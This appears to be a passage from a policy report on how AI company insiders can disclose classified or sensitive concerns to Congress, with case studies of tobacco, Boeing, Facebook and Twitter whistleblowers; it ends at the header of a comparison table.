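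An agency could also revoke the engineer's clearance, leaving her unable to do the job even if the company wanted to keep her. Intelligence-community policy forbids revoking a clearance in reprisal, for contractors as well as employees. An agency has a defence if it shows that it would more likely than not have made the same decision without her disclosure. That standard is easier to meet than the "clear and convincing" one that employers face under Sarbanes-Oxley.

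### Classified work for the rest of the military

Section 3234 covers contractors for listed intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the CIA. The eight companies' May 2026 agreements are with the Defense Department, and an engineer who supports a model on an Army network may have no connection with any listed agency.

She would have to rely on the defense contractor law, which gives her no right to disclose classified information. The 1998 act may not help her either, because if the model recommends targets or plans supply routes, its failure may not involve an intelligence activity.

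Her safest recipient for the classified details is the Defense Department's inspector general, whom the defense contractor law also names. She could tell staff of an armed services committee, in unclassified terms, that she has made a report about a programme. The committee could then ask the department for a classified briefing. Unlike the 1998 act, the defense contractor law sets no deadline for sending her complaint to Congress.

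An engineer who supports the same model for both the NSA and the Army may therefore have to rely on different laws for two reports about the same fault. Before making each report, she should ask a lawyer which customer's work it concerns.

### What happens if she tells an ordinary member?

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, because they get access to classified information by holding office. But executive agencies consider whether a member needs to know a particular secret, and they usually share the most sensitive ones only with certain committees or leaders.

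If the engineer gives classified NSA test results to a senator who is not on the Intelligence Committee, section 3234 does not protect her, because it does not name that senator as a recipient. She could lose her clearance and her job. She could also be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, which carries up to ten years in prison for wilfully giving national defence information to a person "not entitled to receive it".

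An AI company employee who gave classified results to a senator might argue that an elected senator is entitled to them. She could also point to a clause in section 3234, which says that nothing in the section's protections authorises punishing an employee who "lawfully discloses information to Congress". That clause is not limited to the intelligence committees. But the word "lawfully" leaves open whether her disclosure was legal, and she would risk conviction if a criminal trial had to settle the question. Her position would be worse if she gave the results to an aide without a clearance. The senator's immunity for revealing secrets in a legislative session would not cover her.

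The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* protects federal employees who give Congress classified information if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. This rule might let a NASA scientist tell any committee about a classified AI test, but it does not cover a company engineer who worked on the same test.

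An ordinary member of Congress can help without hearing secrets. An engineer can say that she has a classified concern and ask how to reach the right committee. The member's staff should stop her if she begins to describe it.

### Dangerous but unclassified material

An unpublished evaluation of how well a model helps with biological weapons could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, as could details of a security weakness that would let a thief copy the model. Such information is not classified by default if a company produced it for itself. Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception, because federal law restricts it even if a private company worked it out.

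Government testing can make it harder for AI company insiders to avoid revealing classified information. Lau and Frame report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done since 2024. A draft executive order, which President Trump declined to sign in May 2026, would have created a classified process for measuring advanced capabilities. If the government classifies its own test of a model, the company's separate test may remain unclassified. An employee who knows both results has to be careful not to reveal the classified one when describing the other.

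An engineer can discuss unclassified results with any congressional office without a clearance, but her contract and trade-secret law may still restrict her, especially if her company has broken no law.

Export rules also cover some technical information with military or weapons uses, and showing it to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Giving it to an American senator would not be an export, but sharing it with a foreign researcher whom the senator's staff consult might be. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would also make it a crime to send trade secrets abroad without authorisation.

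Congressional staff may handle unclassified files much less carefully than classified ones. An aide could forward an evaluation containing hazardous information to an expert by ordinary email without breaking any secrecy law. An insider should therefore agree on handling rules with staff before handing anything over.

### Secure rooms and closed sessions

Congress has sensitive compartmented information facilities, which are rooms for reading and discussing the most sensitive classified material. They are built to guard against eavesdropping, and visitors leave their phones outside. The Office of Senate Security, established in 1987, provides secure space, stores classified documents and handles clearances for Senate staff. The House has its own security office.

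An office could also ask to use a secure room for reading an unclassified biological evaluation. Readers would not legally need clearances, but cleared staff are used to working without phones or personal copies. The engineer could show them the evaluation on paper and take it away afterwards.

Committees can take testimony in closed session. A Senate committee can vote to close a hearing to protect national defence secrets or certain confidential business information. A House committee can do so if public testimony would endanger national security. A detailed account of a model's biological capabilities should meet that test even if no one has classified it. The full Senate can also meet in secret if one senator moves to do so and another seconds it, but a committee is better suited to questioning a technical witness.

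Members and staff can be punished for revealing what they hear. Under Senate rules, a senator who discloses confidential business risks expulsion, and an employee risks dismissal and punishment for contempt. House members must take an oath of secrecy before they receive classified information. But each chamber disciplines its own members, and expulsion requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate censured Benjamin Tappan in 1844 for giving a newspaper confidential documents about a treaty to annex Texas, but it has never expelled anyone for a leak.

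### Leaks from Congress

In 1995 Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, told Representative Robert Torricelli that a Guatemalan officer on the CIA's payroll was linked to the killings of an American and the spouse of another American. Torricelli, who sat on the House Intelligence Committee, made the allegations public. The House did not punish Torricelli, but the CIA later revoked Nuccio's access to its secrets, which badly damaged his career, even though he had gone to a member of the right committee.

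Secure rooms do not prevent leaks by people who are allowed inside. In June 2002 CNN reported the contents of messages the NSA had intercepted just before the September 11 attacks. The intelligence committees had discussed the messages in a closed session shortly before CNN's report. An FBI investigation led to no charges. In 2018 James Wolfe, the Senate Intelligence Committee's longtime director of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. He went to prison for two months, though prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information.

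Unclassified material can leak too. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unclassified draft of its report on the Iran-Contra affair, which concerned secret arms sales to Iran.

These cases cannot show how often Congress leaks, because most leakers are never caught and executive officials leak as well. By law, intelligence agencies must report to Congress every six months on their investigations of leaks to the press, but the law does not require Congress to count its own leaks. The known cases mostly involve political secrets that made good news stories. A table of biological test results might interest reporters less, but a single leak of it could do more harm.

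### Disclosing in stages

An insider can limit the damage from a leak by giving Congress technical details only when it needs them.

An insider should first find out whether any of the information is classified. A lawyer experienced in classified work can help, but she should not show him classified material unless he is authorised to see it. If she is unsure, she should treat the information as classified and take it to an inspector general.

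If the material is unclassified, an insider's first message to congressional staff can describe the problem in general terms. She might say that her company has an unpublished test result that contradicts its public claims about biological risk. This is enough for staff to decide whether they are interested, and it would not help anyone build a weapon.

Next, she and the office should agree on who will receive the details, where they will meet and whether anyone can keep copies. If the office has no suitable staff, it can bring in a cleared committee aide or, with her consent, a government specialist.

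She can then show that person only the technical evidence she needs to prove her point. Staff may need to know the test's date, its result and who in the company received that result. They rarely need the questions testers asked the model or its answers. If an expert has to check those, they can do so separately and tell the committee only whether the company's account is accurate.

A security weakness needs fixing quickly. An engineer who can safely report it inside the company should do so before more people learn how to exploit it. If she fears retaliation, congressional staff can ask a suitable government agency to warn the company without naming her.

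William Saunders's testimony about security at OpenAI in effect completed the first stage, and the subcommittee could have followed it with a closed session.

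## Tobacco industry insiders before Congress

In the spring of 1994, the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, chaired by California Democrat Henry Waxman, was investigating whether cigarette makers adjusted nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted. The subcommittee obtained research and memos that two tobacco companies had kept secret for years. None of the material was classified, but contracts and a court order restricted what the insiders who knew about it could disclose.

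### The Philip Morris rat experiments

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to run a laboratory studying nicotine's effects on the brain. The company hoped to find a nicotine substitute that smokers would find as rewarding but that would do less harm to the heart. DeNoble describes the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, from a later government lawsuit against the industry. Staff brought in the laboratory's rats at night or in the early morning, and for about two years he could not discuss the work at the company's research meetings.

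DeNoble, Paul Mele and their colleagues found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which government scientists treated as a sign that people might abuse a drug. When Philip Morris's president toured the laboratory in November 1983, he asked whether the result meant that nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer. The following April the company closed the laboratory and told DeNoble to kill the animals. He testified that the company said it did this because his work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation.

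DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. He withdrew a 1983 paper when it was close to publication. Jack Henningfield, a government expert on nicotine, said in Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* that the withdrawal set the field back at least six years. In 1985 Philip Morris refused to let DeNoble publish his research, and in 1986, after he and Mele presented some of it at a conference, a company lawyer warned him that he had broken the agreement.

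Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted DeNoble in February 1994, and he met Waxman's staff in March, while the agreement still bound him. On 25 March the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told the subcommittee about the 1983 paper. Waxman released copies six days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994). The research became public before Philip Morris allowed the scientists to discuss it.

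On 14 April the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath. William Campbell, the chief executive of Philip Morris USA, denied that smoking was addictive or that his company had suppressed the paper, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*. He said that others had already published its main finding, and that DeNoble's rats had shown no physical dependence when the nicotine stopped. DeNoble agrees that the rats showed no withdrawal symptoms, but says the study that found this was the only one the company encouraged him to publish.

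Philip Morris then released DeNoble and Mele from their confidentiality agreements, and they testified on 28 April. The company had just denied suppressing the research, so keeping the two men silent would have been awkward. But the release was the company's choice, and another company might refuse. A subpoena would have given the scientists a defence that did not depend on their former employer's consent.

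The subcommittee also had technical help that congressional staff often lack. Kessler and his staff met DeNoble in early April, with one of Waxman's aides present, so people who understood drug research could examine his account before he gave it in public.

### The papers Merrell Williams copied

In 1988 Merrell Williams took a $9-an-hour job at a Louisville law firm, sorting documents to help Brown & Williamson (B&W), the maker of Kool cigarettes, defend itself against smokers' lawsuits. Over four years he smuggled out thousands of pages, some in the lining of his overcoat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). B&W's general counsel had called nicotine "an addictive drug" in a 1963 memo.

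Williams tried and failed to interest a reporter, an anti-smoking group and a federal prosecutor. In 1993 his lawyer told the law firm about the copies, raised a claim over health problems that Williams blamed on smoking and the stress of the job, and demanded $2.5 million. The firm sued Williams, B&W joined the case, and a Kentucky court ordered him to return the papers and not to disclose them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole* (1994) reported that he handed over two boxes.

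Other copies survived. Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general, flew a set to Washington and gave it to Waxman. On 5 May 1994, Waxman asked B&W for its 1960s research on the effects of nicotine. The first news stories about the papers appeared two days later.

Brown & Williamson called Williams a thief, and his demand for money helped its case against him. But his motives had little bearing on whether the memos were genuine, because the company had the originals and could check his copies against them.

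### *Brown & Williamson v. Williams*

B&W obtained subpoenas that ordered Waxman and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the subcommittee, to bring the papers to its lawyers' offices. The company wanted to inspect and copy them for its case against Williams. The congressmen moved the dispute to federal court and invoked the Speech or Debate Clause. A trial judge cancelled the subpoenas in June 1994. A federal appeals court upheld his decision in August 1995, in an opinion by Silberman (1995), *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams*.

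Under the Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for any speech or debate in either chamber. Courts apply the Clause to everything members do in the legislative process, including committee investigations. The protection is absolute for these activities, so a court does not weigh it against a company's need for the information.

The Clause does not stop prosecutors from charging a member with taking a bribe, or a person from suing over defamatory remarks that a member repeats outside Congress. It also does not protect giving an investigation's documents to people outside Congress. Members or aides who help steal documents can lose their immunity, so an aide should never ask an insider to copy files without permission.

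B&W argued that the Clause mainly protects members from lawsuits and gives them less protection against orders to produce documents. Silberman answered that the text mentions questioning but not lawsuits. The company also said that its request did not threaten the integrity of Congress, because the company accused neither congressman of wrongdoing. He replied that "integrity" means the ability of Congress to work without interference, not its members' reputations. Companies that could inspect a committee's files would learn what it was examining and what it might do next.

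B&W then relied on *Gravel v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a grand jury to ask how a senator had obtained the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Silberman thought the Clause might protect Congress less against a criminal investigation than against a private lawsuit. An AI company therefore probably cannot use its own lawsuit to search a committee's files for an insider's name, but prosecutors investigating a theft of trade secrets may be able to ask the committee who supplied them.

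The judges assumed that Williams had stolen the papers and that attorney-client privilege covered them. An earlier decision let committees use material that someone else had obtained unlawfully. B&W objected that Congress could have subpoenaed the papers from the company, which would then have had a chance to claim privilege. Silberman saw some appeal in this argument. He doubted that Congress could keep whatever stolen property it received, and gave the example of a thief who hands a committee an unpopular person's psychiatric records. He also suggested that members might be prosecuted for knowingly receiving stolen goods.

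The court did not have to settle those questions because B&W was asking only for copies, had never said it lacked the originals, and could not explain how another set would repair the harm from the theft. The opinion leaves open whether an owner could demand stolen property back from Congress. An AI company might have a better claim than B&W if an insider gave a committee a copy of its model, because much of the model's value depends on nobody else having it.

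In 2021, the D.C. Circuit relied on the ruling when it rejected an attempt by Judicial Watch, a conservative group, to obtain subpoenas issued during an impeachment inquiry.

### Why the ruling did not protect Williams

The Clause did not cover Williams, who was neither a member of Congress nor an aide and had taken the papers before Congress was involved. The appeals court ruled only on the subpoenas to the two congressmen, so B&W could continue to sue Williams in Kentucky for breaking his contract and taking its documents.

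The trial judge had been more sympathetic. Greene (1994), in *Maddox v. Williams*, wrote that there is a constitutional right to tell the government about violations of federal law, and that it protects the informer from retaliation. But he gave no opinion on whether B&W could win damages from Williams. An insider would be unwise to rely on his remarks, because they supported a second ground for cancelling the subpoenas, based on the supremacy of federal law, and the appeals court rejected that ground.

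The two courts also differed over confidential sources. The subcommittee had promised its source confidentiality, and Greene feared that breaking the promise would discourage other sources. Silberman thought it strange to worry about discouraging people from stealing documents. But he let Congress keep its investigative files confidential, which gives sources some indirect protection.

Prosecutors never charged Williams, and B&W eventually dropped its suits against him and Scruggs. Scruggs had bought Williams a house and a sailboat and paid him $3,000 a month for over a year, and B&W's lawyers used this support to attack Williams's credibility. A whistleblower who loses her income may need financial help, but accepting it can make her look like a paid witness.

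### Jeffrey Wigand's route through the courts and the press

Jeffrey Wigand was B&W's head of research until the company fired him in March 1993. He blamed the dismissal on his objections to coumarin, an additive in pipe tobacco that a government report had called a carcinogen. He later told the House Committee on Education and Labor (2007) that B&W sued him in September 1993 for revealing his salary, and stopped his severance pay and health cover. One of his daughters had a serious medical condition, and to get the benefits back he signed a new agreement that forbade him to discuss the company's internal workings unless its lawyers were present or had approved what he would say.

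Congressional staff approached Wigand in early 1994. He said he would need a subpoena to testify, and in his account he does not mention receiving one from Congress. He did help the staff understand tobacco science. He told B&W about these contacts, as his agreement required, and then received two anonymous calls threatening his daughters. He does not identify the callers. Starting in May, he secretly advised the FDA, entering its offices under assumed names.

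The public eventually heard his story through CBS, a newspaper and a state lawsuit. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, but the network held it back because it feared being sued for interfering with his confidentiality agreement, according to a programme transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). In November he testified in Mississippi's case against the industry, even though a Kentucky court had threatened to hold him in contempt. The *Wall Street Journal* published the sealed testimony in January 1996, and CBS broadcast its story soon afterwards.

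Brown & Williamson had sued Wigand again, this time for theft of trade secrets. It dropped the case in June 1997, after state attorneys general, who had bargaining power that Wigand lacked, threatened to abandon settlement talks with the whole industry.

In 2007 Wigand said that he "was not protected by any whistleblower statute" during the ordeal, and that he would have come forward sooner if one had protected him. A ban on dismissal would not have been enough, because B&W did much of the damage after it fired him. He also needed protection from secrecy terms and lawsuits, as Sarah Wynn-Williams did about three decades later when Meta enforced her agreement.

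### The change of majority in 1995

When Republicans took control of the House in January 1995, Waxman lost his chairmanship and with it the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas. Thomas Bliley, a Republican from Richmond, Virginia, where Philip Morris had its research centre, became chairman of the full committee and did not continue the inquiry. Frontline's transcript shows that at the April 1994 hearing he had obtained extra speaking time for two of the executives.

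Waxman could still speak on the House floor, where the Clause protected him. In a July 1995 speech in the Congressional Record (1995), he compared Philip Morris's secret nicotine research with Campbell's sworn statement that the company did not manipulate nicotine. He also put company papers into the record, including a 1969 plan to teach a rat to seek out cigarette smoke, but he could not make Campbell return to explain them.

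The new majority eventually turned to tobacco. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath*, prepared for a January 1998 hearing with tobacco executives, compares the 1994 testimony with later documents. By then journalists, the FDA and the states had continued the investigation for three years with little help from the House.

### What followed from the disclosures

The Justice Department investigated whether the seven executives had committed perjury, but never charged them. They had testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, so prosecutors would have had to prove what each man really believed. Wigand said that watching his former boss deny the dangers under oath at the hearing convinced him to help the FDA.

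The states had more success in court. Mississippi sued the industry in May 1994, and in 1998 the companies agreed to pay $206 billion to 46 states. Moore, who brought the Mississippi case, said that Williams's papers had helped beat the industry. Congress deserves little credit for how the papers were used in court, since Moore had helped deliver them to Waxman, and journalists and academics also had copies.

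An earlier national settlement, worth $368 billion, needed legislation from Congress. It would have limited class actions and punitive damages, and a House hearing examined whether those limits were fair to people who had not agreed to them. Congress did not pass the legislation, and the states made their own agreement with the tobacco companies.

FDA regulation of tobacco did depend on Congress. DeNoble gave the FDA an affidavit, and Wigand taught its officials how companies designed cigarettes. The agency claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in FDA v. Brown & Williamson (2000) that Congress had not given it that power. Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, fifteen years after DeNoble and Mele testified. Waxman sponsored the bill after Democrats had regained the House.

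## Boeing and Facebook employees before Congress

Insiders from the aviation and social media industries have testified before Congress since 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner's design before an American company can sell it, but no agency has to approve a social network. Aviation workers also have their own whistleblower law, while employees of Facebook and Twitter have had to rely on laws written mainly to protect investors. AI companies are closer to the social networks in these respects.

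### The aviation whistleblower law

The aviation law, 49 U.S.C. 42121, dates from 2000. It forbids employers from punishing someone for reporting a suspected violation of an FAA rule or standard, or of another federal aviation safety law. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that violates no rule or law. That gap matters less in aviation than it would in AI, because FAA standards cover so much of an airliner that an engineer who sees a danger can often find a standard to cite.

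The employee must give the information to "the employer or Federal Government". That wording should cover a report to a senator, since Congress is part of the federal government, though the law does not name it. She complains to the Labor Department under the same procedure that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would adopt. Unlike that bill, however, the law does not let her take the case to a jury if the department is slow.

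Until the end of 2020, the law covered airlines and their contractors, so a Boeing employee had to argue that Boeing was a contractor. John Barnett, a former quality manager at the company's 787 factory in South Carolina, brought a claim in 2017. It was still unresolved when he died in March 2024.

### Ed Pierson's warnings about the 737 factory

Edward Pierson told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee what he had seen as a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington (*Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, 2019). In 2018 the factory was raising output from 47 to 52 planes a month while short of parts and skilled workers. Late jobs rose to more than ten times the normal number, and quality problems increased by over 30 percent. In June Pierson emailed the head of the 737 programme, recommending that Boeing stop the production line and saying he was hesitant about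 putting his family on a Boeing plane.

At a meeting in July, Pierson said he had seen the military halt operations over lesser safety problems. According to Pierson, the executive replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Pierson retired on 1 August.

On 29 October a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and spoke several times to its general counsel. In February 2019 a company lawyer told him that Boeing had found no sign of hidden safety problems. Pierson then appealed to the board. Less than three weeks later an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

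Pierson then took his concerns to the government. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, took months to arrange a telephone interview and later told him that his concerns fell outside its work on the crashes. The FAA treated his letter as a call to its safety hotline and suggested that it might interview him, but he heard nothing more. An insider may therefore have nobody to talk to even in an industry with an expert regulator.

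Pierson testified on 11 December 2019. He had not prompted the inquiry, which began three days after the second crash, according to DeFazio and Larsen (2019), the Democrats who led it. His letters had not secured a promise to investigate his claims. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, appeared at the same hearing, and FlightGlobal reported that members pressed him to review the claims thoroughly. Dickson promised to investigate, according to *Following Whistleblower Testimony, FAA Administrator Vows to Investigate Boeing* (2019), published by Constantine Cannon, Pierson's own law firm.

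Pierson's emails were good evidence that he had warned Boeing, but they could not prove that the factory had caused the crashes. In both accidents, a faulty sensor gave false readings to MCAS, flight-control software that then repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Pierson suspected that production problems explained the faulty sensors, but Indonesian investigators traced Lion Air's false readings to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from production for the false readings in the other crash, while the NTSB thought the sensor had probably hit a bird.

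The committee's Democratic staff published their final report in September 2020. They blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, as well as the FAA's weak oversight. They also described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, a phrase Senate investigators quoted four years later.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a year after Pierson testified. The act extended the aviation whistleblower law to employees of aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers. The *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic staff, names five whistleblowers who helped shape the act, including Pierson.

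Staff have reason to praise their sources, but some of the links they describe between disclosures and the act are specific. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, complained that the FAA lacked the expertise to judge how pilots would interact with complex software. The act ordered the FAA to train its staff on the subject and review its methods. After two crashes and 346 deaths, Congress would probably have passed a safety law without Ewbank or Pierson, but they had more influence over its contents than over whether it passed.

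One of the act's main targets was the FAA's practice of letting a manufacturer's employees certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. In early 2021 the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. The act required the FAA to approve each of them and assign them advisers to whom they could report pressure from the company.

The FAA missed the act's deadlines for reviewing its own staffing and for convening a panel of experts on Boeing's safety culture. The panel should have started work in January 2021. It reported in February 2024, and the FAA accepted all 53 of its recommendations that September, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). New witnesses helped the committee follow the delays. Richard Kucera, formerly of GE Aviation, told staff that he had been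 responsible for preparing engines for the same tests he conducted on the FAA's behalf.

The case of Martin Bickeboeller, another of the five and a senior Boeing engineer, shows that a warning can take years to resolve even when a regulator agrees with it. He complained to the FAA in 2014 about suppliers to the 787. Boeing managers removed him from the programme and lowered his performance scores, according to HeraldNet. In 2016 the FAA upheld his claims about an Italian supplier but did not examine the others. He dropped his retaliation complaint that year, saying he wanted to work with Boeing on the underlying problems. In October 2021 he filed another complaint with the FAA.

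Boeing responded to the Senate report by saying that employees could raise concerns anonymously and were protected from retaliation, according to FLYING's *Senate Committee's 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*.

### Sam Salehpour and the gaps in the 787

Sam Salehpour was still a quality engineer at Boeing when he testified before the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on 17 April 2024. He had gone to the FAA that January and had also contacted the staff of Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman. In March, Blumenthal and the senior Republican, Ron Johnson, opened an inquiry.

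In *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour*, Salehpour (2024) said that Boeing had pressed sections of the 787's fuselage together with about 165 times the recommended force, which could hide gaps and stress the joints. Workers are supposed to press the sections together lightly, measure any gap and fill it with a thin spacer, called a shim, if it exceeds 0.005 inches. Company data on 28 planes showed that up to 98.7 percent of the gaps above this limit had no shim. Salehpour believed the problem affected more than 1,000 planes in service.

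Boeing called Salehpour's claims "inaccurate". Its engineers said the process left gaps no larger than 0.005 inches 99 percent of the time, according to Fortune (2024). Both this figure and Salehpour's 98.7 percent could be correct, because Boeing was describing all the gaps and Salehpour was describing only those above the limit.

The larger disagreement was over whether the remaining gaps and the extra force would weaken the plane. Salehpour attached his own slides and other internal documents to his testimony. In one of these documents, a Boeing researcher estimated that poor shimming and excessive force could cut a plane's life from 53,400 flights to 11,800. Salehpour said nobody at Boeing had been able to show him tests done at the force the company was using. Boeing answered that it had tested the airframe far beyond normal service and found no fatigue.

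A Senate subcommittee cannot settle that kind of dispute, but the FAA can. It had already halted 787 deliveries for nearly a year from 2021 over production problems, including fuselage gaps, and it also investigated Salehpour's claims. According to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*, his lawyer, Debra Katz, said an FAA investigator told her in December 2024 that the agency's report was finished. She understood from him that the agency had substantiated many of the concerns. Six months later the FAA had still not published the report, so the public had only her second-hand account of its findings.

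Salehpour testified that Boeing had moved him to the 777 against his will and excluded him from meetings. He said a supervisor had told him, "I would have killed anyone who said what you said". He apparently still works for Boeing, according to *Sam Salehpour*, a profile on the entertainment site The Cinemaholic linked to a Netflix documentary. The profile credits the Whistleblower Protection Act, but that law covers civil servants. The aviation law, as amended in 2020, would protect him instead.

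### Penalties and production limits

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA then took its toughest measures, limiting production of the plane to 38 a month and sending about 35 people to audit the factories for six weeks. The auditors recorded 97 alleged breaches by Boeing.

Congress published details that the FAA and Boeing had not. *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the audit's findings and a May 2024 company survey. Only 47 percent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards. This supports what Pierson and Salehpour had said about Boeing's priorities, but it cannot prove their technical claims. Congressional committee leaders had also asked the Transportation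 Department's inspector general to examine the FAA, and he found in October 2024 that its processes for resolving Boeing's production problems were "not effective".

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations. It found that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who certified planes on the FAA's behalf, to approve a 737 MAX that the colleague had already judged non-compliant. The 2020 act was supposed to prevent such pressure. Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the payment became public only in September. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) quotes Blumenthal's complaint that Boeing could absorb such fines as a cost of business. The FAA said it had imposed the maximum fine the law allowed.

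The FAA can also stop Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for its new planes, which may worry the company more than a small fine. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It returned that authority for some planes in September 2025 and for all of them in July 2026, after eight months in which its inspectors and Boeing's had found similar production quality, according to the FAA (2026). No agency had a similar power over the technology companies whose employees testified in the same years.

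### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, who worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussions before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, and her lawyers sent complaints to the SEC and redacted copies of the documents to Congress. The *Journal* began publishing its stories that September. On 5 October she testified before a Senate consumer protection subcommittee, which Blumenthal also chaired.

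Frances Haugen needed both the SEC and Congress. Her complaints that Facebook had misled investors gave the SEC something to investigate and brought her within Dodd-Frank's protection. Instagram's effect on teenagers is not in itself a securities matter, but senators could discuss that harm directly and propose a law against it. The Signals Network notes that an insider can work with the SEC and Congress at the same time.

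According to one Facebook slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems, and that some of the research relied on small samples. These were fair points about the research's limits, and readers could judge them for themselves because Haugen had supplied the slides and Facebook had published some of the research with its own notes.

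Facebook's head of safety had told the subcommittee a few days earlier that the company would not retaliate against the whistleblower for going to the Senate. Blumenthal promised Haugen that senators would "do anything and everything" to protect her from retaliation and legal action. Neither promise had the force of a statute, but Facebook is not known to have sued her. The company was tougher on Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

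Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram in late September, after the *Journal*'s stories and before the hearing with Haugen. No public SEC case against the company is known to have followed her complaints. In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta, formerly Facebook, over harm to young users. They had begun investigating soon after her disclosures.

### Peiter Zatko's settlement with Twitter

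Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security until it fired him in January 2022. That July he sent complaints to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and the material also went to Congress. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to its live systems and user data, and that many of its servers ran outdated software. He testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 13 September.

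Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance. Its chief executive declined to appear at the hearing, so senators could not question the two men together.

Zatko's claims resembled William Saunders's later testimony about security at OpenAI, but Zatko, unlike Saunders, could also allege that his company had broken a binding order. Twitter had agreed to maintain a security programme when it settled an FTC case in 2011.

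The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Twitter had agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million over his lost pay. The settlement barred him from speaking publicly about his time there but, unusually, allowed him to testify to Congress and file government complaints. An AI company employee negotiating an exit could ask for the same exception and ask that it explicitly name Congress.

Peiter Zatko's testimony about Twitter had little visible effect on the law. Elon Musk cited Zatko's allegations while trying to withdraw from his purchase of the company, then completed it six weeks after the hearing. No enforcement action based on the disclosure is publicly known.

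### The survey of teenagers and the virtual-reality studies

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram. On the day Haugen testified, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives the results of a survey in which about one in eight users under 16 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the previous week. He took the email and the survey to the Senate in November 2023.

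Meta objected that a survey of users' experiences measures something different from the number of posts that break its rules. That is true, but Béjar's complaint was that the company relied on the number of rule-breaking posts, which he thought missed much of what upset teenagers.

In September 2024 Meta introduced accounts for teenagers with stricter default settings. It was also facing lawsuits, a pending bill and years of bad publicity by then, so it is unclear how much Béjar's testimony contributed. A year later he and academic researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta called their report misleading.

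Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, the former Meta researchers who testified in September 2025, had studied the company's virtual-reality products. They and other current and former employees had given Congress a large set of internal documents. They alleged that lawyers screened and sometimes blocked research into risks to children. Sattizahn said managers ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta said the documents gave a false picture and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

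According to the researchers, Meta's lawyers tightened control over this work after Haugen's leak. If so, her disclosures also made Meta less willing to record the next problem. An AI company could respond similarly by running fewer dangerous-capability tests or not writing down the results. California's SB 53 makes this harder for large developers, but no federal law does.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

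Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, four months after Haugen testified. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee approved a different version, but the full House never voted on it, and the bill expired in January 2025.

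Despite sympathetic hearings, the version that the Senate passed almost unanimously therefore never became law. Some House members opposed it because they worried about its effect on free speech, and technology companies lobbied against it. Its sponsors introduced the bill again in May 2025, and it was still pending at the start of 2026.

### Outcomes compared

| Insider and disclosure | Hearing | Agency action | Legislation | Time elapsed | What happened to the insider |
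|---|---|---|---|---|---|
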